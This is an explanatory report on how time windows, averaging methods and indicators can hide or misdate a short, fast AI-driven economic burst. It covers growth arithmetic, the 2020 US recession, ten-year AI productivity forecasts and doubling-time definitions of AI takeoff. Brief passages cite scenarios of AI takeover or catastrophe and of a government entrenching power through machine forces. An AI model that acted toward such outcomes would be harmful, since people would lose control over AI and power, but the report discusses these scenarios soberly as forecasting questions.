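# Measuring the impact of AI when the change may be short and fast: time windows, metrics and early detection

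## What is measured, and what makes an impact transient

Economists measure the impact of a technology by tracking a quantity, such as a country's output, and estimating how much of its change is due to the technology. Statistical offices publish most of these quantities every quarter or every year, and forecasters often state theirs as yearly averages over a decade or more. These methods suit a technology like electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change science, the economy or the balance of power at unprecedented speed for months or a few years, after which the pace would drop again. Yearly figures might not show such a change until it was over. Other researchers expect AI to spread slowly, in which case the ordinary statistics will be enough.

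### The basic measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. An island that bakes a million loaves a year, sells them at $3 each and makes nothing else has a GDP of $3 million. "Real" GDP excludes price changes, so a rise in the price of bread does not count as growth. Gross world product (GWP) is the GDP of all countries added together. If the only other country in the world has a GDP of $7 million, GWP is $10 million. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If the islanders work 100,000 hours a year, their labour productivity is $30 an hour.

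Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that isn't explained by people working more hours or having more machines and buildings to work with. Economists calculate it by subtracting the growth in labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth in output. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic about the US economy up to 2030, puts labour's share at 60%, which leaves 40% for capital. With those weights, if output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 3%, TFP grows by 3 − (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 3) = 1.2%. TFP growth includes gains from technology that lets the same people and machines produce more, but it also includes anything else that wasn't measured properly.

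A growth rate is the change divided by the starting value, so going from 100 to 103 is growth of 3%. Successive percentage changes can't simply be added. An economy that grows by 50% and then shrinks by a third is back where it started. Logarithmic growth, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the end value to the starting value, can be added. The same two changes are +0.405 and −0.405, which sum to zero. The two measures nearly agree for small changes (3% is 0.0296 in logarithms) but differ more for large ones. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, US GDP in 2030 is 32% above its path without AI, or 0.28 in logarithms.

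An annualised rate shows how much output would grow in a full year if it kept growing at the pace of a shorter period. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts annualised US growth in July to September 2026 at 4.3%. Output rose by only about 1.06% in those three months, which would compound to 4.3% over four such quarters. Annualising therefore magnifies quarterly fluctuations about fourfold. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows the annualised rate rising from 0.1% at the start of 2025 to 4% one quarter later, then falling to 0.2% by the end of that year. Anyone looking for a sudden change has to distinguish it from swings like these.

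Doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the logarithmic growth rate. At 2% a year, an economy doubles in 35 years. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the working paper, pairs growth of 15% a year with a doubling every 4.5 years. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Leam, 2026) gives the rate more exactly as 15.4%. That matches a 4.5-year doubling if 15.4% is a logarithmic rate; at an ordinary 15.4%, doubling would take 4.8 years. The difference matters more at higher rates. An economy growing at an ordinary 100% a year doubles in twelve months, while one growing at a logarithmic 100% doubles in a little over eight. Rates from here on are ordinary unless otherwise stated.

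Growth rates like these are easy to misjudge. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the annual growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich in that time would take growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6%.

### A spike, a step and a lasting acceleration

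Suppose that output grows at 2% a year, then for six months at an annualised 100%, then at 2% again. The six months of fast growth multiply output by the square root of 2, a rise of about 41%, which would take seventeen and a half years at the normal rate. The rest of this report uses this example, called the standard burst. It is not a forecast, and its peak growth rate is more than six times the one in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Its size and dates are known exactly, so anyone can check how much of it appears in a given statistic.

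The standard burst is a step, because the economy keeps what it gained. If the gain disappeared again, the same six months would be a spike. In a lasting acceleration, growth moves to a higher rate and stays there. Each path in the table starts at 100. The assumptions are that the spike reverses within the following six months and that the acceleration raises growth from 2% to 5% a year.

| Path of output | After 6 months | After 5 years | After 20 years |
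|---|---|---|---|
| No change (2% a year) | 101 | 110 | 149 |
| Spike | 141 | 110 | 149 |
| Step (standard burst) | 141 | 155 | 208 |
| Lasting acceleration (5% a year) | 102 | 128 | 265 |

The acceleration is barely visible at first and takes between eleven and twelve years to overtake the step, but in the long run it matters more than either of the others. A step in the *level* of output looks like a spike in its *growth rate*, which shoots up and then returns to 2%. Someone who sees only the later growth figures could conclude that nothing had lasted, even though output is permanently 40% above its old path.

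In the model of Korinek and colleagues, AI that speeds up research produces a very slow step in the level of knowledge. Ideas get harder to find as their stock grows, so a one-time increase in research effort eventually raises that level but leaves long-run growth unchanged. In the extreme scenario, research input ends up 0.28 higher in logarithms, which would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but the stock has risen by only 0.6% by 2030. The model leaves out the feedback in which research improves AI and AI then automates more research, and the paper calls these effects likely a lower bound. A lasting acceleration or a sudden step would have to come largely from that feedback or from very rapid automation of ordinary work.

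The length of an episode is a poor guide to how long its consequences last, and output is not the only thing that can change permanently. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted thirteen days and could have led to nuclear war, yet no growth statistic would single out those days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, imagines the past century's events squeezed into a decade, with that crisis lasting 31 hours. It raises the concern that people would make hard-to-reverse decisions under such pressure. As a mild precedent, it cites the early protocols and laws that still shape the internet. It also describes a much worse possibility, in which a government whose army and police are loyal machines could entrench itself during a short period of upheaval and then last for a very long time. How likely that is remains open to argument.

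### Why the effects might be brief

One reason an impact may be transient is that fast growth runs into limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a software feedback loop in which AI systems improve the methods for building AI, and the resulting systems improve them further. If doubling research effort more than doubles the software's performance, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. If it yields less, the first generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the next, and that generation might manage only a factor of 1.5. The result is a "flash of improvement" that slows from the start. The paper gives roughly even odds to the accelerating case, and even then the loop must eventually level off. Training runs can grow by another factor of about 10,000 before they hit limits on electricity and other inputs, probably within a decade. The paper's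 growth rates are ten-year averages, and it notes that most of the growth in a given factor could occur within a short part of the decade.

Delays between rounds of improvement could split a transition into several bursts. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, getting new chip technology into production takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. In its "bumpy" scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows until AI begins to speed up chip design or manufacture. Forethought calls its numbers "very rough" and sets aside regulation and conflict when it estimates the odds of acceleration. The thousandfold gain is in AI capability, and does not establish how much GDP would rise or how soon.

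A more ordinary reason for an impact to be transient is that it comes from an investment boom that ends. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that US investment in data centres has climbed sharply, while the effects of AI on aggregate productivity still appear small. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, attributes the growth in the first estimate for that quarter to AI investment and consumer spending. Construction counts towards GDP when the building goes up, whether or not anyone later makes good use of it. If spending on domestically built data centres rises from 1% to 2% of GDP within a year, it adds about a percentage point to that year's growth. Holding it at 2% adds nothing more, and a return to 1% takes the point away again. Unless the data centres make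 the rest of the economy more productive, the boost to growth is temporary. The boom may end, but Carollo and colleagues expect investment to rise further.

The labour market could also go through a bad period and then recover. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, 3.8% of the labour force is between jobs in normal times. AI then reduces demand for office and professional workers, and their wages fall too slowly to keep them all employed. Those who lose their jobs have to look in other fields, where employers hire them less readily, and unemployment rises while they move. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed by 2030. Once all the adjustments are complete, everyone in the model earns the same wage, typically a higher one. But the simulation stops in 2030 with unemployment still high, so the scenario does not show the recovery that the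 model implies in the long run.

Unemployment could spike and then recover while the earnings of the people who lost their jobs stayed lower. The model leaves out this loss because it assumes that workers who switch fields immediately earn the full new wage, even though they leave old skills behind. According to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026), economists told Kevin Warsh of the US Federal Reserve that white-collar workers may face a "China shock", a reference to the factory jobs that American towns lost to Chinese imports in the 2000s. Many of those towns had not recovered a decade later.

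### The case for decades

By contrast, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread the way earlier technologies did. They argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. After a model is developed, somebody has to turn it into a product, users have to learn it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, despite the obvious drawbacks. Better AI does not remove such obstacles, because they lie outside the AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan writes that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades." A run of impressive new models does not refute this argument, which already allows for rapid progress in capabilities.

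Moll and Imas reach a similar conclusion from growth theory. They think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, and they show that a textbook growth model with innocent-looking assumptions can turn it into explosive GDP growth. But they think too many things would have to go right together. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of shifting to things that still need human labour or scarce materials. Somebody has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the value. AI must also automate research. For the next 10 to 15 years, they regard growth of 4–5% a year as a more reasonable baseline than anything above 10%, and they have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

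Adoption so far fits both views. The economists in the Central Banking report describe the use of AI as "wide but shallow", and Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Korinek and colleagues point out that muted effects would appear both in a modest scenario and at the very beginning of an extreme one. In their simulations, almost all of the divergence between scenarios comes after 2027.

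If the slow view is right, slow indicators are enough. Growth of 4.5% instead of 2% makes an economy 55% larger after ten years instead of 22%, and any yearly series would show the difference. A delay of some months in publishing a figure matters little when the change takes decades. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the normal-technology framework holds "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and yearly statistics are badly suited to detecting one. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to see the need for faster indicators, since *AI as Normal Technology* describes plans to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning system for capability thresholds. Anyone who thinks a burst is possible therefore has a reason to want faster indicators, even if they don't expect it to happen.

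### Window, averaging and indicator

Anyone who publishes or forecasts such figures chooses a window, an averaging method and an indicator, often without comment. The window is the period a figure covers. The standard burst can fill two quarters completely, but it takes up only half of a year and a twentieth of a decade. The averaging method is how change within the window is calculated. One can compare December with the previous December, compare this year's average output with last year's, or spread the total growth evenly over several years, and the answers differ when output moves unevenly. The indicator is the quantity measured. A burst in AI research, or in the power of one company or government, might hardly affect GDP while it lasted. Getting one of these choices right does not make up for getting another wrong, because a weekly series of the wrong quantity can miss a burst altogether,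 and a ten-year average of the right one can hide it nearly as well.

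## How averages over fixed periods hide or misdate a burst

Calculating average growth over a window takes only two readings, output at the start and output at the end. Divide the second by the first, take the natural logarithm, and divide by the length of the window in years, T:

average logarithmic growth = ln(end ÷ start) ÷ T

Raising *e* to the power of the result and subtracting 1 turns it back into an ordinary percentage. The calculation uses only the two readings, so an economy that grew steadily for ten years gets the same average as one that barely grew for nine and then jumped, if both started and ended at the same size.

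Logarithmic growth can be added across periods, so we can calculate how much of the standard burst remains after averaging. Six months at an annualised 100% contribute 0.347 to the total. Six months at the usual 2% would have contributed 0.010, so the burst adds 0.337. Averaging over a window of T years spreads that amount across the whole window, which gives extra growth of 0.337 ÷ T per year, so doubling the window halves the extra growth.

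| Window containing the burst | Extra logarithmic growth per year | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (the burst alone) | 0.673 | 100% |
| 1 year | 0.337 | 43% |
| 5 years | 0.067 | 9.1% |
| 10 years | 0.034 | 5.5% |
| 20 years | 0.017 | 3.7% |

Without the burst, every entry in the last column would be 2%. Growth of 43% in one year would be alarming, but an average of 3.7% a year over two decades just looks like good growth. The average is 4.9% over 12 years and 4.3% over 15, which is within the 4–5% that Moll and Imas regard as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline and a standard burst could therefore produce the same long-run average, even though living through them would be very different. Their bet avoids this problem because it covers growth in each year.

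The average also doesn't show how much output had grown by any point within the period. Average growth of 5.5% a year over ten years raises output by 71%. If growth was steady, output was up 31% after five years. If the burst came in the first year, output was already up 55% by then, and if it came in the last year, only 10%. A government deciding in year five whether to prepare would face a quite different situation in each case.

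### Where the window begins and ends

A spike has even less effect on average growth. Once output is back on its old path, growth averages exactly 2% over any window that contains both the rise and the fall, whether the window is one year long or twenty.

A window that includes only half of the episode gives a misleading average, which is worse than showing nothing. A five-year window that closes at the top of the spike gives 9.1% a year, the same as for the standard burst, so a reader can't tell that the gain is about to disappear. A five-year window that opens at the top gives −4.6% a year, which looks like a long depression, although the economy lost the gain in the first six months and then grew normally for four and a half years.

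Forecasts over fixed periods have the same problem. If a standard burst begins on 1 January 2037, a correct forecast for the ten years to the end of 2036 would be growth of 2% a year. Moving the ten-year window six months later raises the correct forecast to 5.5% a year. Both forecasts are right, but the first gives no hint that anything unusual is close. People choose horizons for convenience, usually a round number of years, so a burst may begin just after the forecast period ends.

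### Calendar years

Even a one-year window can put a burst in the wrong year. "Growth in 2027" normally means how much higher average output was in 2027 than in 2026. A rise in December affects only one month of that year's average but, if it lasts, all twelve months of the next year's. With quarterly data, a lasting rise in output between the third and fourth quarters adds a quarter of its size to that year's growth and three-quarters to the next year's.

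If the standard burst runs from July to December, the yearly average grows by about 12% that year and 30% the next, after the burst has ended. Anyone who dated the burst from these figures would put most of it a year too late. If the burst runs from January to June instead, the yearly average grows by 32% and then 10%.

A common alternative is to compare fourth-quarter output with that of a year earlier. This dates the burst more accurately, but the fourth quarter is a three-month average, so if the burst is still under way in December, part of that year's growth is counted in the next year's figure. Comparing output on the last day of December with output a year earlier would be even more accurate, but no statistical office measures GDP for a single day.

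| Method | Burst January–June: that year | Next year | Burst July–December: that year | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly average on yearly average | 32% | 10% | 12% | 30% |
| Fourth quarter on fourth quarter | 43% | 2% | 31% | 11% |
| End of December on end of December | 43% | 2% | 43% | 2% |

The last row is not foolproof either. A burst from October to March would appear in it as two consecutive years of about 21%.

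Annualised quarterly rates come closest to the real dates. For the July–December burst, the rates are 2%, 44%, 100%, 42% and 2%. The burst lasts two quarters but raises the rate in three, again because each rate compares one quarter's average with another's. The timing and size of the peak are still correct.

Annualising overstates short disturbances because it treats them as if they would last a year. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates that the interruption of public services during the federal government shutdown in late 2025 took about 1.0 percentage point off annualised growth in the fourth quarter. The lost services amounted to roughly a quarter of 1% of that quarter's output.

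### The United States in 2020

The pandemic slump is the best recent test of these measures because, much like an upside-down spike, it was very deep, very short and mostly reversed within the year. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025), a data table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives annualised growth of −5.2% in the first quarter of 2020, −28.0% in the second, 34.9% in the third and 4.6% in the fourth. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) gives −2.1% for the full year. Growth from the fourth quarter of 2019 to the fourth quarter of 2020 was −0.9%. These official figures are still current because the revision described in BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) goes back only to the start of 2021.

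All of these figures are correct, but any of them could mislead a reader. Output fell by 7.9% from one quarter to the next in the spring of 2020, which is 28.0% at an annual rate. It rose by 7.8% in the third quarter, or 34.9% at an annual rate, but was still 2% lower than at the end of 2019. The full-year figure of −2.1% describes the economy's total production fairly but hides the sharp fall and rebound within the year. Over the five years from 2019 to 2024, the slump is not visible in average growth, which was 2.4% a year according to BEA, only a little below the rates of 2.5%, 3.0% and 2.6% in the three years before the pandemic.

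Annual averages also place part of the recovery in the wrong year. Output in the fourth quarter of 2020 was about 2.5% above the 2020 average. If it had stayed at that level throughout 2021, the official growth rate for 2021 would still have been about 2.5%. The actual rate was 6.2% in BEA's 2025 figures, so about two-fifths of the growth credited to 2021 had taken place by the end of 2020.

Quarterly figures were also too coarse for the 2020 US recession. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates American recessions by the month. Its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021) put the peak in February 2020 and the trough in April, making this two-month recession the shortest on record in the US. Official GDP figures are quarterly, so the committee relied on monthly series for employment, consumer spending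 and income excluding government transfers, which all hit bottom in April. The second-quarter GDP figure combines that low point with the first two months of recovery.

The committee might not have counted the episode as a recession under its usual definition, since it normally looks for a decline that lasts more than a few months. The previous shortest recession, in 1980, lasted six. But the committee also considers how deep a decline is and how widely it spreads through the economy, and it decided that the size of this one outweighed its brevity. A rule based on duration alone would have left the worst quarter since the series began in 1947 out of the list of recessions. The announcement came fifteen months after the trough.

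### Surveys that look once a month

Many monthly surveys cover only part of the month, so they can miss a short episode. The US unemployment rate, for example, comes from a household survey about a single week, normally the one that includes the 12th. Anyone who did even an hour of paid work that week counts as employed, so a spell of unemployment is recorded only if it covers the entire week.

The survey weeks are a little over four weeks apart on average. If spells of unemployment begin at random, a two-week spell has roughly a one in four chance of being counted, and a three-week spell has slightly less than an even chance. Only spells of about six weeks or more are certain to be counted. If a company dismisses a thousand clerks on the 16th and they all find work by the 6th of the next month, the survey will never record them as unemployed.

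Surveying unemployment in only one week a month barely distorts the unemployment rate in a steady economy, because about as many short spells are in progress that week as in any other. But a count of the people found unemployed in a year's twelve surveys would be lower than the number who were unemployed at some point that year, and a sudden wave of unemployment that rose and fell between two survey weeks would not appear at all. Even a lasting wave can appear a month late. The survey week for March 2020 ended on the 14th, just before most businesses closed, so the mass layoffs of late March first appeared in the April figures.

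The definition of employment also caused problems. The separate survey of employers counts everyone on the payroll as employed, including people paid to stay at home. NBER considered the household survey partly because it excludes people on paid furlough.

### A rule that takes eight years

*Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) looks for the turning points at which countries began to grow faster, because averaging over many years hides them. Its rule for identifying these points has become a standard reference, and this section applies it to the standard burst.

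For each country and each possible starting year *t*, they take output per head in the eight years from *t* to *t* + 7 and fit a straight line through its logarithms. The slope of the line is the growth rate. They do the same for the eight years that end in *t*. The year counts as the start of an acceleration if it meets three conditions:

- growth after *t* is at least 3.5% a year;
- growth after *t* is at least 2 percentage points higher than before;
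- output per head at the end of the period is at least as high as its earlier peak, which rules out mere recoveries.

If several neighbouring years qualify, the start is the year where a bend in the trend line best fits the data. With data from 1950 onwards, the method finds 83 accelerations in countries of more than a million people. The estimated chance that a country will have one in any given decade is about 25%.

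A short spike does not pass a test based on growth over eight years. Suppose output rises from July to December and the rise reverses over the next six months, while population stays constant. With yearly averages, growth over eight years never increases by more than 1.3 percentage points, whichever starting year is used. That is the right result for someone studying economic development, but it would be a serious omission for someone worried about what a government or a company might do during six months of extraordinary power.

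The standard burst meets the rule's conditions, since the fitted growth rate rises from 2% to 6.2% when the eight-year window starts the year before the burst. The rule therefore puts a six-month burst in the same class as the rapid growth in Indonesia after 1967 (5.5% a year) and South Korea after 1962 (6.9%). Hausmann and colleagues describe their episodes as sustained for eight years, but their conditions apply to the trend over the whole period, and one half-year of very high growth can raise that trend enough to qualify. The rule also fails to date the burst precisely. Any year from six years before the burst to one year before it qualifies as the start, because an eight-year window that begins well before the burst still includes it.

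The rule also cannot distinguish a step from a lasting acceleration, since growth that rises from 2% to 5% and stays there meets it too. To separate them, Hausmann and colleagues looked at growth over the ten years from *t* + 7 to *t* + 17 in the 69 episodes with enough later data. In 37 cases growth stayed above 2% a year, in 16 it was positive but slower, and in the other 16 output per head fell. For the standard burst, this method would take seventeen years to show that the fast growth had not continued.

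The rule was designed to explain history, and none of this is a criticism of it for that purpose. The paper calls its thresholds "defensible, but admittedly arbitrary", and reports that windows of five years instead of eight produce 125 accelerations, while windows of ten years produce 37. The results also depend on the data. Of the 56 episodes that could be checked against a second international dataset, 25 had the same starting year in both, 15 differed by one or two years, 6 differed by more than two years, and 10 did not qualify in the second dataset.

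### Ten-year forecasts of AI and productivity

The best-known forecasts of what AI will do for productivity cover ten years and usually circulate as yearly averages. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from the tasks that make up people's jobs. Economy-wide gains depend on what fraction of tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, apply the same formula with different numbers:

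TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of the value

The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, compares the inputs to two estimates. Acemoglu's are 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%, which multiply to 0.66%. Aghion and Bunel's are 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, which multiply to 6.8%. Dividing these totals by ten gives the headline figures of 0.07 and 0.68 percentage points a year. Most of the attention has gone to the tenfold gap between the estimates, but the division by ten also deserves attention.

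The formula has no timetable. Time enters mainly through the second input, the share of tasks that will be worth automating by the end of the decade. Aghion and Bunel start from an estimate that 23% of exposed computer vision tasks are currently worth automating. They expect this share to reach about 50% in ten years if computing costs fall by 22% a year, or about 80% if costs halve every year. They use the 50% figure. The result is a total after ten years, and it is compatible with any path to that total. As the MIT Stone Center notes, the annual figure is the constant rate that would compound to the total.

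So a yearly average of 0.68 points could come from a barely perceptible improvement every year, or from no gain for seven years and then a gain of 6.8% in a single quarter, which would raise that quarter's annualised growth by some 30 percentage points. Acemoglu's total of 0.66% would produce a much smaller burst. Even if it all arrived in one quarter, it would add only about 2.7 points to the annualised rate, less than ordinary quarters often differ from one another.

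A small ten-year total rules out a large productivity gain that lasts until the end of the decade. The standard burst leaves output 40% above its old path, about six times the total that Aghion and Bunel expect. Anyone who accepts their figure has to reject a burst of that size within the decade, unless it came from a vast expansion of machinery instead of higher productivity. But the total does not rule out a spike that reverses before the decade ends, or anything that happens after the ten years.

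The calculation also leaves out AI's contribution to producing new ideas, which Aghion and Bunel think could permanently raise the growth rate by an amount that is hard to estimate. It therefore omits the feedback between AI and research, the mechanism that would make timing matter most.

Aghion and Bunel's second method is based on history and relies even more on averages. In Europe, annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 points, from 1.8% in 1899–1913 to 3.1% in 1921–1932, as factories adopted electricity. In the United States, it rose by 0.8 points, from 1.4% in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, as information technology spread, then fell to 1.0%. If AI is like one of these waves, it will raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 points over the next decade. They expect the boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI. Averages over a decade or more cannot show whether growth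 rose smoothly or in a few short surges, so a forecast based on them may be smoother than the growth it is modelled on.

The starting date also rests on an analogy with electricity, whose gains took about thirty years to appear. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, which puts the gains from AI in the next few years. If the lag were forty years, much of the gain would come after the forecast period.

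Their paper also describes rapid gains from adoption within one firm. When an American firm gave its customer service staff an AI assistant, the productivity of those who had it rose by 14% in the first month and levelled off at about 25% after three months. Productivity jumped for each group of workers, but national figures would combine many such jumps into a gradual rise as long as firms adopted at different times. The ten-year average therefore depends on an assumption about how staggered adoption will be. If many firms adopted within the same few months, national productivity would rise more steeply, in something like a burst.

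More recent work still uses the decade as its unit. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) estimate the effect for 65 American industries at up to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year over the next ten years, which would compound to a little over 9%. Korinek and colleagues publish only cumulative gains over the six years to 2030. To make these comparable with other estimates, the MIT Stone Center converts the 13.4% gain in their extreme scenario into 2.1 points a year. The conversion is arithmetically correct, but almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. If the whole gain arrived in the last three years, it would amount to about 4.2 points a year, twice the six-year average, after three years of no gain.

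### What long windows are good for

There is still good reason to use long windows, because quarterly growth is erratic. In the second quarter of 1978, the annualised rate in FRED's table was 16.4%, faster than the peak in Anthropic's extreme AI scenario. The next quarter it was 4.1%, and growth over the four quarters of the year was 6.7%. The annualised rate has exceeded 15% in four quarters since 1947 (two in 1950, one in 1978 and one in the rebound of 2020), and none of them is now considered the start of an economic explosion.

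Annualised US growth rose from 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 to 3.4% in the third, according to the first estimate for that quarter, BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The difference amounts to about 0.3% of output, well within the range of ordinary fluctuations. It would still be easy to attribute the rise to AI, because the growth rate increased by more than half while companies were spending heavily on data centres.

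Shorter windows also produce more apparent turning points. Hausmann and colleagues find one acceleration in Uganda, in 1989, but point out that another method, which sets no minimum time between breaks in the trend, finds three breaks there within five years. Identifying all three may be useful for studying Uganda's history, but probably not for planning a budget.

How much a longer window helps depends on the kind of change, and it does not make a step in output easier to detect. If the output figure at the end of the window is 1% too high, the error adds about 4 percentage points to an annualised quarterly rate, 1 point to a yearly rate and only 0.1 points to a ten-year average. But a longer window reduces the effect of a step on the growth rate by the same proportion, so the standard burst is about 34 times as large as the error in every window that contains it.

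A lasting acceleration is different because its effect keeps accumulating. If growth rises from 2% to 5% a year, output after one quarter is only 0.7% higher than it would have been, and a 1% measurement error could hide the difference. After ten years, output is 34% higher.

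## Defining fast and slow takeoff by doubling times

People who expect AI to become very powerful argue about the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to a dominant one. They often use doubling times for this instead of growth over a fixed period. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) takes the usual categories from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories are hard to apply because nobody has settled what marks the beginning and end of a takeoff.

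In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that can be checked against data on world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and in general a doubling in 4*n* years before one in *n* years. Christiano expected somewhat weaker AI to transform the economy before the most powerful systems arrived, and he used the definition to state that expectation as a prediction about growth. Even a four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, about six times the world's recent pace.

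### Running the test

As a procedure, the definition has three steps:

1. Find the earliest one-year interval over which output at least doubles, and note the date on which it starts.
2. Look for an interval of four years or less, ending on or before that date, over which output also at least doubles.
3. If there is one, takeoff was slow. If there isn't, it was fast. If step 1 finds nothing, there has been no takeoff to classify.

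The table applies these steps to four invented series of yearly figures.

| Path of world output | Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Growth starts at 3% and rises by half every year | 341% | Slow |
| Growth is steady at 3%, then quadruples every year | 76% | Fast |
| Growth is steady at 3%, then output triples in one year | 13% | Fast |
| Standard burst | No one-year doubling | None |

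Growth on the second path quadruples at each step, from 3% to 12%, 48% and 192%. The path still counts as "fast", even though it has no jump.

The standard burst raises output by 43% over the best one-year interval and by 52% over the best four-year interval. Neither is a doubling, so the burst doesn't count as a takeoff under this test. It doesn't meet the general version either, because output doubles within 18 years of the start of the burst but was already doubling every 35 years, which is well under four times 18. To double output within a year, a six-month burst would need an annualised rate of about 290%. Two standard bursts within four years would complete a four-year doubling, and any one-year doubling after that would count as part of a slow takeoff, even if it was abrupt.

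The test also gives its result late. On the first path, the four-year doubling is complete after seven years, two years before the one-year doubling begins. At that point, observers would know that any takeoff would be slow, but not that one was coming, since growth could still fall back. On the third path, the test gives no warning, because nobody can say that the first one-year doubling has begun until output has doubled, and the statistics take further time to appear. So the test gives advance notice only of a slow takeoff, when people need it least.

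Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, expects the extreme version of the third path. Discussing the definition, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about whether weaker AI will affect output first. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends, because regulation and reluctance will keep earlier systems from changing much. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little if approval still takes months. Narayanan and Kapoor cite similar obstacles as a reason to expect decades of gradual change, but Yudkowsky thinks they only keep the warning signs out of the statistics. If he is right, the takeoff would count as fast under the definition, but no one would be alive to measure it.

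Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, give slow takeoff a 57% probability. The estimate comes from 221 people answering the question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018).

### Twelve thousand years of output

AI Impacts checked whether a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be unprecedented. For each date in a long series of world output, they calculated how long the economy had taken to double, then looked for an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long. They found two apparent cases with no such earlier doubling. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also appears to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no record of a doubling in the 24,000 years before.

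The three centuries after 1300 come close to a fast takeoff. Output doubled in that time and had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years, but it had already doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Part of the growth after 1300 was also recovery from a decline.

Most of the series comes from the economist Brad DeLong's *Estimating World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), which multiplies estimates of population by estimates of income per head. DeLong inferred the income figures before 1820 from population growth at the time, because world population in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries grew faster when income was higher. The fall in output between 1100 and 1300 is a product of this method. Population rose over that period, and output also rose in DeLong's alternative series, which holds income constant before 1500.

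The older cases rest on very few numbers. The doubling after 4000 BC is essentially a population estimate rising from 7 million to 14 million. Output had already grown by 79% in the previous 4,000 years, so an estimate for 4000 BC about 12% higher would supply the missing earlier doubling and remove the exception. The table has only two readings between the endpoints of the six millennia before 4000 BC. If income is assumed constant, output rises by 74% over those six millennia instead of doubling, though the doubling finishes only about two centuries later and still has no precedent. DeLong also mentions one authority who puts the population around 5000 BC at eight times the usual figure, which would remove the exception after 4000 BC and make the one at the start of agriculture much more sudden.

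Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, quotes the historians McEvedy and Jones on their widely used population figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

Despite this uncertainty, the record since 3000 BC shows no fast takeoff. Even the Industrial Revolution counts as slow. In DeLong's preferred series, output doubled between 1800 and 1850, but it had also more than doubled in the two centuries before. A fast takeoff would therefore be a sharper break than industrialisation was. That is a reason to think it unlikely, but only a modest one, because the record contains few large accelerations.

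### Slow progress that looks fast

The doubling test depends on output, and AI can improve steadily for years before output grows noticeably faster. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, an online post, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, total output barely changes until the AI part is almost as large as the rest, and then it rises sharply. The doubling test could therefore classify a takeoff as fast even though the technology progressed gradually.

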